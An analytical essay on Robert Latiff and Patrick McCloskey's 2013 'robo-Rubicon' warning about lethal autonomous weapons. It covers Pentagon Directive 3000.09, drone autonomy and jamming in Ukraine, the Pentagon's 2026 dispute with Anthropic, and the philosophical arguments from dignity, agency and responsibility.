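# Robert Latiff on lethal autonomous weapons and the "robo-Rubicon"

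## Robert Latiff and the 2013 Wall Street Journal article

Robert Latiff is a retired United States Air Force major general who teaches the ethics of weapons technology at the University of Notre Dame. *With Drone Warfare, America Approaches the Robo-Rubicon*, an opinion piece by Latiff and the journalist Patrick McCloskey, appeared in the Wall Street Journal in March 2013. Latiff and McCloskey (2013) warned that armed forces were moving toward "lethal autonomy", their term for a weapon's power to select and attack human targets without a person deciding on each attack. They argued that giving machines this power would cross a moral line, which they called the "robo-Rubicon", and that there would be no way back.

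### Latiff's career and his course on weapons ethics

Latiff served in the military for 32 years, according to the biography that accompanies McCloskey's later essay, *Closer to the Robo-Rubicon*, and spent much of that time working on technology. The University of Colorado's *Major General (Ret) Bob Latiff* lists a tactical nuclear weapons unit among his commands (tactical weapons are shorter-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield). His last posting was at the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that builds and operates American spy satellites, where he directed advanced systems and technology. He retired in 2006 and became a defence contractor.

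In *Nobody's Ready for the Killer Robot* (2017), the Bloomberg columnist Tobin Harshaw asked Latiff, in effect, why he had turned to ethics. Latiff cited the invasion of Iraq and the abuse of detainees by American soldiers at Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad, which he said had bothered him a lot. He also said that he had never heard anyone, in the military or during his time as a contractor, ask whether they should be doing some of the work they were doing. He was careful not to call the work unethical, but complained that "nobody ever asked the question". When pressed for examples, he named synthetic biology and electromagnetic weapons. He did not mention robots, so autonomy was probably not what first troubled him.

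Latiff's doubts about Iraq went further than he told Harshaw. Samuel Freedman's 2014 New York Times profile, *A General in a Classroom Takes on the Ethics of War*, reported that Latiff, then a one-star general, had considered retiring in protest before the invasion. A four-star mentor told him not to bother, since nobody would notice. *Ethics for Wars to Come*, on the blog All in One Boat, quotes the passage and criticizes him for staying.

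Latiff told the University of Notre Dame, for *Researching Ethical Warfare Technology*, that the course began when he simply called the university's Reilly Center for Science, Technology, and Values and described his concerns. Notre Dame first offered the undergraduate philosophy course, "The Ethics of Emerging Weapons Technologies", in 2010. Students read about drones, cyberwarfare, data mining and drugs or implants for soldiers. Latiff (2022) writes in *Technology as a Challenge to Peace* that the course examines these technologies using the laws of armed conflict and just war theory, the tradition of moral rules on when and how war may be fought. McCloskey, the author of a book about a Catholic high school in Harlem, sat on the Reilly Center's advisory board, which is presumably how the two came to write together.

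### In, on and out of the loop

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further human action. This is close to the Pentagon's own wording. The definition depends on what the human operator does and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out, so a fairly simple device can qualify.

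People in the field usually classify weapons by the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, a November 2012 report that called for a ban, clearly explains the three positions.

A weapon with a person *in* the loop attacks only on a human command. The armed Predator and Reaper drones over Afghanistan worked this way. The crew might be half a world away, but one of them decided to fire. A "fire and forget" missile also has a person in the loop, because someone chose the target before the missile steered itself there.

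When a person is *on* the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while someone watches and can override it. The usual examples are guns that shoot down incoming munitions, such as the Navy's Phalanx and its land-based version, the C-RAM, which American forces deployed in Iraq in 2005. Peter W. Singer, a robotic warfare expert quoted by Human Rights Watch, says the C-RAM's operator has little more than a veto, with half a second to use it.

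When a person is *out* of the loop, they play no part after the weapon is activated. Most examples at the time were weapons that could work this way but did not yet do so. South Korea installed SGR-1 sentry robots along its border with North Korea for testing in 2010. The sentry detects people by heat and motion and waits for a soldier's command to fire its machine gun, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. McCloskey gives the example of the Mark 48 torpedo, which he says could easily operate with complete lethal autonomy.

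The border between the second position and the third is blurry, so Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous even with a person on the loop if the supervision was too limited to make a real difference. Latiff and McCloskey had the same worry when they wrote of "no more than a veneer of human control". Someone with half a second to object and every reason to trust the computer is on the loop by definition, but may have little real control.

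### Directive 3000.09

When the article appeared, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons was less than four months old. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, had issued Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, on 21 November 2012. It chiefly requires designers to build such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

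The rest mostly covers who must approve each kind of weapon. Three kinds could go through the normal purchasing process: semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected; supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attack and do not select people as targets; and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. Everything else, including any robot meant to select and attack people on its own, needed approval from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, before formal development and again before entering service. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary could waive the conditions of this senior review, except the legal review.

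A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft also had to be designed so that it would not start selecting new targets by itself if it lost radio contact. This rule addressed one of the situations in which Latiff and McCloskey expected people to be removed from the decision, which was lost contact in a war against a capable enemy.

The Pentagon's policy does not prohibit lethal autonomy or require a human in the loop for every attack. According to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. The Congressional Research Service explains that "human judgment" is broader than manual control and means that people decide how, when, where and why to employ the weapon. A commander who understands how an autonomous weapon behaves, chooses where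 and when to use it, and releases it may well have exercised appropriate judgment in the Pentagon's sense without seeing any of the targets.

Latiff has not always described the policy this way. In 2013 he and McCloskey quoted the key phrase correctly and said it looked "more like wishful thinking than realistic doctrine". Four years later he told Harshaw that the Pentagon's 2012 policy required a real person to be "in the loop" at all times, and complained that no implementing guidance had followed. He was wrong about the requirement, and the mistake matters for his argument. If the policy did require a human in every loop, lethal autonomy could arrive only if somebody broke or neglected the rule. The actual policy allows it with three officials' signatures, which, if anything, makes Latiff's fear that human control will fade easier to justify. In his 2022 essay he repeats the complaint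 without the error, writing that the Pentagon has had a policy on autonomy since 2012 but has not turned it into specific regulations.

The Pentagon reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps the sentence about appropriate levels of human judgment and the senior review, in which the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs replaces the chairman. It adds ethical principles for AI, a working group to support the reviewers, and a flow chart to help officials work out whether a weapon needs the review. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive prohibits no particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the change was not radical and called the result inadequate.

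Some of the smaller edits change which weapons need the senior review. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against physical objects no longer need it. Another edit replaces the sentence about lost communications with one that exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. A drone designed to keep selecting targets after losing its link would therefore count as an autonomous weapon and go to the senior officials, who could approve it.

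The January 2023 version of the directive was still in force in March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service last updated its primer. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum that, as CSIS explains in *Defining Autonomy*, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had quarrelled with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that some Democrats in Congress feared the administration wanted to weaken safety protocols and human input. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons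 Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline fell in early September, but as of early December there is no confirmed successor, so the January 2023 text is the safest to cite, with a note that a replacement is due.

### The article and its reception

Latiff and McCloskey entered a debate that had only just become public. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic had published *Losing Humanity* in the same month as the first directive. *Losing Humanity* argued that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the laws of war, would lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from killing, and would leave nobody who could fairly be held accountable for unlawful killing. It called for a treaty to ban them before anyone built them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations with the same aim, launched publicly in April 2013, a few weeks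 after the article.

The Wall Street Journal article, in the part reposted by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, predicts that over the next two to three decades tight budgets, new technology and stronger enemies will push the armed forces towards large numbers of advanced robotic weapons, until human control over killing is only nominal. It argues that letting machines decide to kill reduces human beings to things and so undermines both the rules of war and democratic society. It ends by calling on military decision makers, politicians and the public to set "parameters for research and deployment", which could then form the basis of national policy and international treaties. The article grants that the robots have real advantages, above all that no soldier need be at risk, and adds drily that politicians will also enjoy the quieter antiwar protests.

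The title refers to the Rubicon, the river that Julius Caesar crossed with a legion in January of 49 BC. Roman law forbade him to cross it under arms, and doing so made civil war inevitable. To "cross the Rubicon" has since meant to pass a point of no return, a comparison that McCloskey's later essay spells out. It fits the moral claim better than the forecast. Caesar knew when he had reached the river, but in the forecast human control erodes gradually, and there may be no particular day on which anyone decides to give it up. Latiff seems to have come round to describing it this way himself, telling Harshaw that autonomy "is going to sneak up on us".

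Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, gave the article its warmest welcome. He responded on the website of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots. Sharkey (2013), in *Death by algorithm is the ultimate indignity says 2 star general*, was plainly pleased to have a general's support. He admired the authors' frankness about the Pentagon's directive and their criticism of Michael Schmitt, a lawyer at the US Naval War College who held that autonomous weapons could protect civilians. He also found their conclusion "strongly in line" with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. That reading is a little generous, because the authors ask for parameters and treaties in the closing passage he quotes, which could mean a ban or something well short of one. Latiff later said he thought a ban was the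 wrong approach.

The Week, a magazine that digests the press, picked the article for its "Best Columns" section. Its summary, which McCloskey quotes, opened by telling readers who were uneasy about drones to wait "until we start sending robotic soldiers into battle". *The Three Laws*, a post published on the political blog The Glittering Eye the day the article appeared, went further than Latiff and McCloskey and called the development of fully autonomous lethal weapons inherently a war crime. A reader named Andy dismissed Latiff as "a career program manager with no operational experience", although Latiff had served in the infantry and commanded a nuclear weapons unit. His better objection was to the forecast. Robot ground vehicles, he wrote, could barely follow a planned route without crashing or breaking down, and they would have to master that long before they could tell an enemy from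 a civilian.

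## Why Latiff expected human control to fade

Latiff and McCloskey expected four practical pressures to gradually weaken human control: the cost of soldiers, the difficulty of staying in contact with remote weapons in a serious war, the speed of computers, and the large number of weapons.

The 2013 article spends only a few sentences on each of the first three, and on numbers it says little more than that the military will deploy a lot of robots. McCloskey developed that last point alone in *Closer to the Robo-Rubicon*. He posted the essay in December 2020, and it begins by placing the 2013 article "seven years ago". But it also calls Ashton Carter the defense secretary, mentions a Swiss referendum "on June 5" and refers to the "current presidential election cycle", all of which point to the summer of 2016. His prices, and his remark that lethal autonomy "hasn't happened—yet", are therefore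 best read as dating from 2016.

### The four pressures

Latiff and McCloskey emphasized money most. Budget cuts, they wrote in the Wall Street Journal, were making robotic autonomy "almost fiscally inevitable". They cited the Reserve Forces Policy Board, which advises the defense secretary, for the claim that personnel consumed half the defense budget. They also cited a study by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, which projected that personnel would take the entire budget by 2039 if personnel costs kept growing at the same rate and the budget rose only with inflation. Many robotic units, they added, cost a tenth of what it takes to put a soldier in the field. But a robot with its own full-time operator still keeps a person on the payroll, so the big savings require enough autonomy for one person to supervise many robots, or for the robots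 to need no supervisor.

McCloskey later gave his own price comparison. An F-35 fighter cost about $100 million, plus $6 million a year to train its pilot, while a Reaper drone cost about $14 million. The comparison supports his case less than he wanted, because people still decide when a Reaper fires. It measures the saving from taking the pilot out of the aircraft, but not any saving from taking people out of the decision to fire.

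A remotely piloted drone sends video to its crew and receives commands in return. The enemy could do little to disrupt this link over Iraq and Afghanistan, but Latiff and McCloskey expected Iran, North Korea or China to make it unreliable. A drone that loses contact can fly home, crash or carry on alone, and only the last is much use to a commander in the middle of a battle. McCloskey wrote in an essay that command of the air had also given lawyers and senior officers time to confer before a strike.

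The argument from speed is that people are the slowest part of the system. In a passage that a reader quoted on The Glittering Eye, Latiff and McCloskey wrote that soldiers would end up "out of the loop" because the human mind cannot process data streams fast enough. A side that waits for a person to think may lose to one whose sensors and weapons exchange information in fractions of a second. But a computer can process the data and still leave the decision to a person, provided the enemy allows a few seconds for it.

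McCloskey added a concern about the number of drones each operator would control. He described a plan by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for a flying aircraft carrier that would release waves of networked drones, and asked how operators could make kill decisions for "several, if not dozens, of drones simultaneously". Operators may face too many decisions at once, even if they would have enough time to make each one on its own.

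### Why only a "veneer" would remain

Latiff and McCloskey acknowledged that in 2013 every decision to kill still passed through many layers of human command. But they called the Pentagon's assurance about human judgment wishful thinking because they thought these pressures would overwhelm it. Requiring engineers to leave room for a person's judgment would not give that person more time, a working radio or more colleagues. They used the phrase "veneer of human control" to describe a situation in which the operator still approves attacks but has no real opportunity to refuse one.

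Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, and each sends a request to fire every two minutes. The operator then has, on average, six seconds for each request. That is enough time to read the computer's label, "armed man", and press a button, but probably not enough to work out whether the man is holding a rifle or a shovel.

Five operators sharing the work would have 30 seconds per decision. Twenty would have the full two minutes, but that is one operator per drone, so the army would no longer be saving on people. The commander could instead approve certain types of target in advance, such as radar vehicles and artillery. If four requests in five concern those types, the drones would attack them without asking, and a single operator would have 30 seconds for each of the rest. But nobody would review 16 of every 20 attacks before they happened. How bad that is depends on which types are approved,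 since a radar vehicle is much harder to confuse with something civilian than an armed man is.

The example also makes the operator's job easier than it would be in practice. It spaces the requests evenly, though real drones would tend to find their targets in bunches, and it assumes that every radio link works.

### What became of the personnel projection

Latiff and McCloskey forecast that human control would fade within two to three decades, and about half that time has passed. Of the pressures behind their forecast, communications has so far proved the strongest and personnel costs the weakest.

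The article's two budget figures are inconsistent. CSBA's *Looking Beyond the Fog Bank* put personnel-related costs, including health care, at 34 percent of the base budget (the budget without war funding) in 2012. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why People Cost*, those costs had been growing by 4.2 percent a year. At that rate, with a flat budget, a 34 percent share would reach 100 percent in 2039, while a share of one half would get there around 2029. Other counts were also well below half. The Congressional Budget Office (2012) found that pay and benefits took a little over a quarter of the base budget request. A Senate Armed Services Committee chart, *Military Personnel Costs Aren't Exploding*, put pay and health care at about a third, the same share as for the previous 30 years. The Reserve Forces Policy Board presumably counted more kinds of costs as personnel costs.

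Todd Harrison, the CSBA analyst behind the 2039 figure, told an audience that he did not expect it to come true. His point was that Congress had to restrain pay and benefits. The condition that the budget stay flat was also doubtful from the start. In *Analysis of the FY 2013 Defense Budget and Sequestration*, Harrison (2012) noted that the Pentagon was planning for growth of 0.1 percent a year above inflation, but warned that such plans had historically been poor predictors of what Congress spent.

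The budget did not stay flat. According to CBO's *DoD's 2026 Budget Request and Plan for Funding* (2026), the $961 billion request for 2026 is one of three high points in the last 50 years after inflation. Military personnel accounts made up $195 billion of it, or about 20 percent. That figure is not directly comparable with CSBA's 34 percent, which included the health program. A fairer test is a related CSBA projection, reported a few weeks after the article in Federal News Radio's *Pay, Benefits, O&M Will Swallow Entire DoD Budget by 2024* (2013), that personnel and operation and maintenance would together take 86 percent of the budget by 2021. In the 2026 request they took 58 percent, or about 63 percent without the one-off money from the 2025 reconciliation act.

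The forecast about personnel costs has therefore been wrong so far, and even a correct forecast would have been a weak reason to expect human control to fade. A government that finds soldiers too expensive can recruit fewer, hold down their pay or, as happened here, spend more, all without using weapons that choose their own targets.

Cost still pushes armies towards autonomy, but mainly because the weapons have become so cheap. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in September 2026 that the "price of lethality" was on "an exponential decrease" (Vincent, 2026, *Gen. Caine urges industry to lean more into 'shared risk'*). The computer modules that investigators have found in self-targeting Russian drones cost a few hundred dollars each. At such prices an army can buy more drones than it has people to fly them, so the cost argument becomes McCloskey's argument about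 numbers.

### Jamming and autonomy in Ukraine

Ukraine is the best test of the argument about communications, since both sides there constantly jam each other's drones. The jamming has mostly led to terminal autonomy, in which a person picks the target and software steers the drone through the last stretch of the attack. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, describes drones that navigate by themselves, keep going under jamming and complete the strike after a person has set the mission. Drones that fly without a constant live link have become fairly common, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Such a drone still has a person in the loop if a person picked its target.

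Latiff and McCloskey were right that the control link was vulnerable, but too quick to conclude that unmanned weapons would be "impossible to protect unless they are made autonomous". Armies in Ukraine have found answers besides autonomy, including drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect and which keeps the pilot in full control. They also overlooked a reason for autonomy that the war has made obvious, which is that drone pilots have become prime targets. A drone that needs no pilot protects people as well as the mission.

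Two reported cases went past terminal autonomy. The earlier was a Ukrainian test in mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters flew towards the front, cut their communications and used onboard AI to find and attack targets. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) puts the death toll at two Russian soldiers. If the account is right, machines selected and killed people without anyone approving the attack, which is lethal autonomy in Latiff and McCloskey's sense. But Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test, and its rules prohibit autonomous targeting at the final stage. Kokhanovskyy is also not a disinterested witness, since he wants those rules changed and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones.

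The evidence for the other case is better. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, among them a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports what investigators learned from the wreckage of this and similar drones. The drones had no antennas. They carried Nvidia minicomputers, and because the Russians had not encrypted the data, investigators could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the kinds of object it was trained to attack. People had sent it to the gas station, where it chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, by itself. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

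Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, calls the weapon fully autonomous, and by the usual definition it was. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, preferred to call it "a preprogrammed tool". The drone's target selection was also narrow. It was searching for a tank of gas, and the people died because they were nearby.

So there is good evidence that a fully autonomous attack has killed people. In these two cases, the only evidence that the machine picked out people as its targets is a developer's claim. More evidence may be slow to come, because a drone with no link transmits no video and leaves no operator's log.

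### Speed, numbers and the Pentagon

The argument from speed was already settled in 2013 for guns that shoot down incoming rockets, and McCloskey accepted such weapons for that reason. The argument is harder to judge for attacks, because the attacker usually has some choice about when to strike.

American practice in 2026 suggests that armed forces will shorten that time even when nobody compels them to. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that the military's Maven software had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the war with Iran, and described it as a way to "amplify human judgment". Witnesses before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, were less comfortable in September. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian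 researcher on AI governance, said AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She said that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation, and that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

This comes very close to the "veneer". But it is an expert's judgment, and nobody at the hearing appears to have measured how long operators take or how often they refuse. Minutes are also much longer than six seconds. Getto (2026), in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, says that an operator who must approve a thousand recommendations in a day is "rubber-stamping". Over a 12-hour shift, a thousand approvals would leave about 43 seconds for each. The effect of speed has so far been subtler than the article predicted. People have stayed in the loop but lost much of the time that made their role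 worthwhile.

The Pentagon clearly intends to field large numbers of autonomous vehicles. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that officials insisted humans would always be in control, while experts expected faster computing and communication between machines to reduce people to supervisors, especially in swarms. But "autonomous" here need not mean that the vehicle selects targets, and a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under formal review. The Pentagon's interest has continued, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, according to *U.S. creates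 new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Still, a plan to buy thousands of drones is not evidence of one operator approving attacks for dozens of them, and this is the least tested of the four pressures.

Caine has been just as open about the move toward autonomous weapons. At Vanderbilt University on 23 April 2026, he said they would be a "key and essential part of everything we do", according to Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026). In September, he told American forces to assume that autonomous systems would hunt them and that the enemy would jam them "across the spectrum" (Harper, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*, 2026). The warning about jamming is Latiff and McCloskey's communications argument, now made by the country's most senior officer. He did not say on either occasion that people would stop approving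 attacks.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the one episode that fits the forecast badly. Anthropic had ruled out the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon rejected both limits, and Hegseth directed that the company be labelled a "supply chain risk". Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that Hegseth then swiftly signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use" of its products. The White House ordered all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools. Anthropic sued, and in late March a judge temporarily blocked both the label and the phase-out order. The government said it would appeal.

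Human Rights Watch took the dispute as a sign that the Pentagon would not keep meaningful safeguards. The dispute shows that the Pentagon did not want any supplier to rule out fully autonomous weapons, and that one company's refusal did little to remove that option while a competitor was willing to sign. It does not show that the Pentagon had such a weapon ready to use. Latiff and McCloskey had imagined humans losing control gradually under the pressure of budgets, jamming and fast computers, but here officials argued openly over whether to keep a limit on lethal autonomy and chose to reject it.

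## The moral argument against letting machines decide to kill

Latiff and McCloskey thought it would be wrong to let machines decide to kill even if the machines worked well. In the excerpts of their article that Sharkey reposted, they argue mainly from human worth and, unlike Human Rights Watch in its report, do not ask who would be to blame if a robot killed the wrong person. Both addressed responsibility later. McCloskey argued in an essay that machines cannot make moral decisions, and Latiff asked in a 2017 interview about the intention and authority of whoever does the killing.

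### The argument in steps

Put together from the article, the essay and the interview, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every person has intrinsic worth, and that includes enemies in war.
2. A robot has no empathy or compassion and cannot recognise that worth, so a commander who lets it decide whom to kill treats the victims as things. This is the argument from dignity.
3. Taking a life is the most serious of moral acts and calls for a moral decision. A robot can follow rules but cannot make such a decision. This is the argument from moral agency.
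4. Just war theory asks whether the killer has the right intention and proper authority. A robot has no intentions, and nobody can yet show that it deserves trust.
5. The rule of law and human rights depend on valuing every individual, useful or not. A society that hands killing over to machines stops doing so. This is the political argument.
6. So lethal autonomy is wrong, whatever its military advantages.

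Dignity, agency, right intention and the political claim are separate reasons for the conclusion, so one can fail without bringing down the others.

McCloskey sometimes claims too much, as when he writes that once armies deploy lethal autonomy, "people can have no more than instrumental value". If human worth is intrinsic, a robot that cannot recognise it does not reduce it, any more than a landslide does. The more defensible claim is that the people who build and release such a weapon fail to respect the worth their victims still have.

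### Would robots obey the laws of war better?

The article answers Michael Schmitt's legal defence of autonomous weapons, which was a reply to Human Rights Watch. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, distinguished weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. He argued that even a weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian may be lawful if the commander uses it only against tanks in a remote desert. In a town it would need sensors and software good enough to tell them apart, which he thought possible in principle. He also pointed out that commanders must already choose the available weapon that would harm civilians least, provided it does the military job as well. If a human-operated weapon meets that test and the robot does not, the law forbids using the robot, even without a new treaty.

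Latiff and McCloskey replied that it was "far from clear" whether robots could distinguish large children from small adults. That was a fair objection in 2013, and Schmitt admitted that writing software to weigh doubt would be "highly challenging", but it would no longer apply once robots could make such distinctions. The article's next sentence, "Surely death by algorithm is the ultimate indignity", is a different argument, and Schmitt barely addresses it. He notes that the rule against unnecessary suffering concerns a weapon's effect on the person it hits, not how the attack comes about. A weapon could therefore satisfy the law and still be an affront to dignity.

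Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has argued that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, Michael Horowitz (2016), who later led the revision of the Pentagon's directive, gives the reasoning that soldiers commit war crimes out of rage and revenge and make mistakes when tired, while machines presumably do neither. He treats this as a theoretical benefit, since the weapons hardly existed then. A robot can also hold its fire even if it will be destroyed as a result, which few armies would ask of a soldier. In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin (2020) adds that robots working alongside soldiers could independently monitor how everyone on the battlefield behaves.

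McCloskey calls this "beside the point", because a robot's actions are not moral however well it behaves. That position is consistent, but if Arkin is right about the facts, insisting on human killers means more civilians will die, and those civilians have intrinsic worth too. McCloskey never explains why the manner of a combatant's death should matter more than whether a civilian dies.

Arkin may be wrong about the facts. Schmitt cites the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, while the crew believed it was descending to attack. But an aircraft's altitude is much easier to determine than who is on board.

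David Deptula, another retired Air Force general, makes the operational case for autonomous weapons in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that uncrewed aircraft can watch a target for longer before firing, that software does not suffer from hunger or stress, and that greater accuracy allows smaller warheads. When he commanded the no-fly zone over northern Iraq in 1998 and 1999, he ordered pilots to drop bombs without explosives on air defence weapons that Iraq had placed beside protected sites. The example shows that precision can save lives, but the impressive restraint was a human commander's, so it is little help in deciding who should choose the target. Deptula also argues that autonomous weapons cannot be indiscriminate because by definition they "can select targets", but a weapon that can select targets may still select them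 badly.

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) answer a similar argument by the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who holds that humans are the problem when it comes to obeying the laws of war. They say he compares real soldiers with an imaginary, perfectly rational machine, whereas actual systems learn from limited and sometimes unsuitable data. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to deploy the weapons now, though better systems would weaken it.

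### Is an algorithm worse than a mortar shell?

The dignity argument has to explain what is special about machines, since people in war die in all sorts of undignified ways. In *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018), the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker writes that there is no convincing explanation of the violation of dignity beyond "strong assertions". He adds that many weapons will have both a remote-controlled and an autonomous mode, so outsiders often won't be able to tell whether a given death was a violation. This would make a rule hard to enforce. But he concedes that an undetected violation is still a violation, just as a peeping Tom violates someone's privacy even if nobody catches him.

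Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, compares autonomous weapons with ordinary ones. A gunner fires a mortar shell toward enemy positions, and it kills one soldier and misses two others. Nobody chose that soldier, who was a combatant "in the wrong place at the wrong time". Suppose instead that a person programs a weapon to attack enemy combatants and the weapon picks the first of three. Leveringhaus cannot see why this selection should wrong the soldier who is killed when the mortar fire did not.

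One possible answer is that the gunner, unlike the machine, knows what death is. Leveringhaus replies that NATO pilots over Kosovo flew at 15,000 feet, never saw their targets, and probably were not thinking mainly about the value of human life. Schwarz and Renic object that even a soldier who fires without knowing who is there understands what it means to kill a person and can take responsibility for it. I think they are right about the soldier, but the difference now lies entirely in the killer, since the victim's death is the same either way. The argument from dignity therefore seems to depend on the argument from agency.

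Philosophers disagree about whether the moral argument has a firmer basis. Robert Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) concludes that the case for calling autonomous weapons "evil in themselves" is weaker than critics sometimes suppose, but still strong enough to justify a prohibition. Sparrow argues that killing by machine fails to express respect for the enemy, or even expresses disrespect. A reply in the same journal, *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), calls the supposed difference between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory" and suggests that respect could be a reason to use robots where they would kill fewer civilians.

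Leveringhaus offers a more modest and the most persuasive version of the agency argument. A soldier ordered to kill can refuse. He may pity a man he is entitled to shoot and let him go. An autonomous weapon that has found its target will carry out its programming, so nobody can reconsider at the last moment. There is some evidence that people use this freedom even at a distance. MercatorNet's *Can we trust killer robots and drones to act ethically* cites an interview with a British Reaper pilot who said that a couple of times he had clearance to fire but decided not to. Leveringhaus accepts that losing this freedom might be acceptable if autonomous weapons saved enough lives, but he puts the burden of proof on their defenders.

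### Intention and the responsibility gap

Latiff's own argument draws on Augustine and Aquinas. He told Harshaw that they would ask whether the person doing the killing has the right intention, is authorized, and is protecting the innocent and preventing unnecessary suffering. Autonomy raises difficulties, he said, "largely because humans are not involved". He also doubted that anyone could demonstrate that such systems do what they should.

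But people are involved earlier. Aquinas listed authority and right intention among the conditions for a just war, so they apply first to the ruler who wages it. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler's 2026 chapter on command responsibility, makes the corresponding point about weapons that a rifle has never needed an intention, because the intention belongs to whoever authorises its use. Latiff could answer that a rifle does not choose whom to shoot, but he would then be relying on moral agency again. His point about trust is separate, and testing could in principle settle it.

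A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes a wrongful death and no person can fairly be held responsible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* credits Sparrow's 2007 paper "Killer Robots" with the fullest version of the argument. Neither the programmer nor the commander could predict what the weapon would do, and punishing the machine would be pointless. If killing in war is permissible only when someone can be held responsible for it, the weapon is impermissible.

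Leveringhaus thinks this excuses commanders too easily, because they know the weapon may behave unpredictably and choose to impose that risk on anyone nearby. Schmitt would likewise hold a commander criminally responsible for using a weapon that cannot recognise civilians in a place full of them. Filler goes further and argues that any gap is an institution's own choice. He compares the commander to a ship's captain who is asleep when her crew causes a collision. The Navy relieves her anyway, because she is responsible for what happens in her absence. He worries that leaders will use software as a "moral car wash", treating a computer's recommendation as permission and no longer feeling that the violence is theirs.

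The captain's case shows that an institution can always assign responsibility, but not that she deserves blame. Losing a command is different from being convicted of killing civilians, and Horowitz asks whether it would be fair to punish a commander for a malfunction that was not his fault. He also notes that an American Patriot missile battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003, and nobody was personally held accountable. Defenders of autonomous weapons can take this as proof that the problem is not new. It is also a reason to doubt that armies will hold someone accountable just because they could.

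### A small combatant or a child

Suppose 1,000 small figures pass a sensor during fighting in a town. A hundred are combatants and 900 are children, and the software classifies each group correctly 95 percent of the time. It will label 95 combatants and 45 children as combatants. If a weapon attacks everyone with that label, almost a third of its victims will be children. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it would attack about one child.

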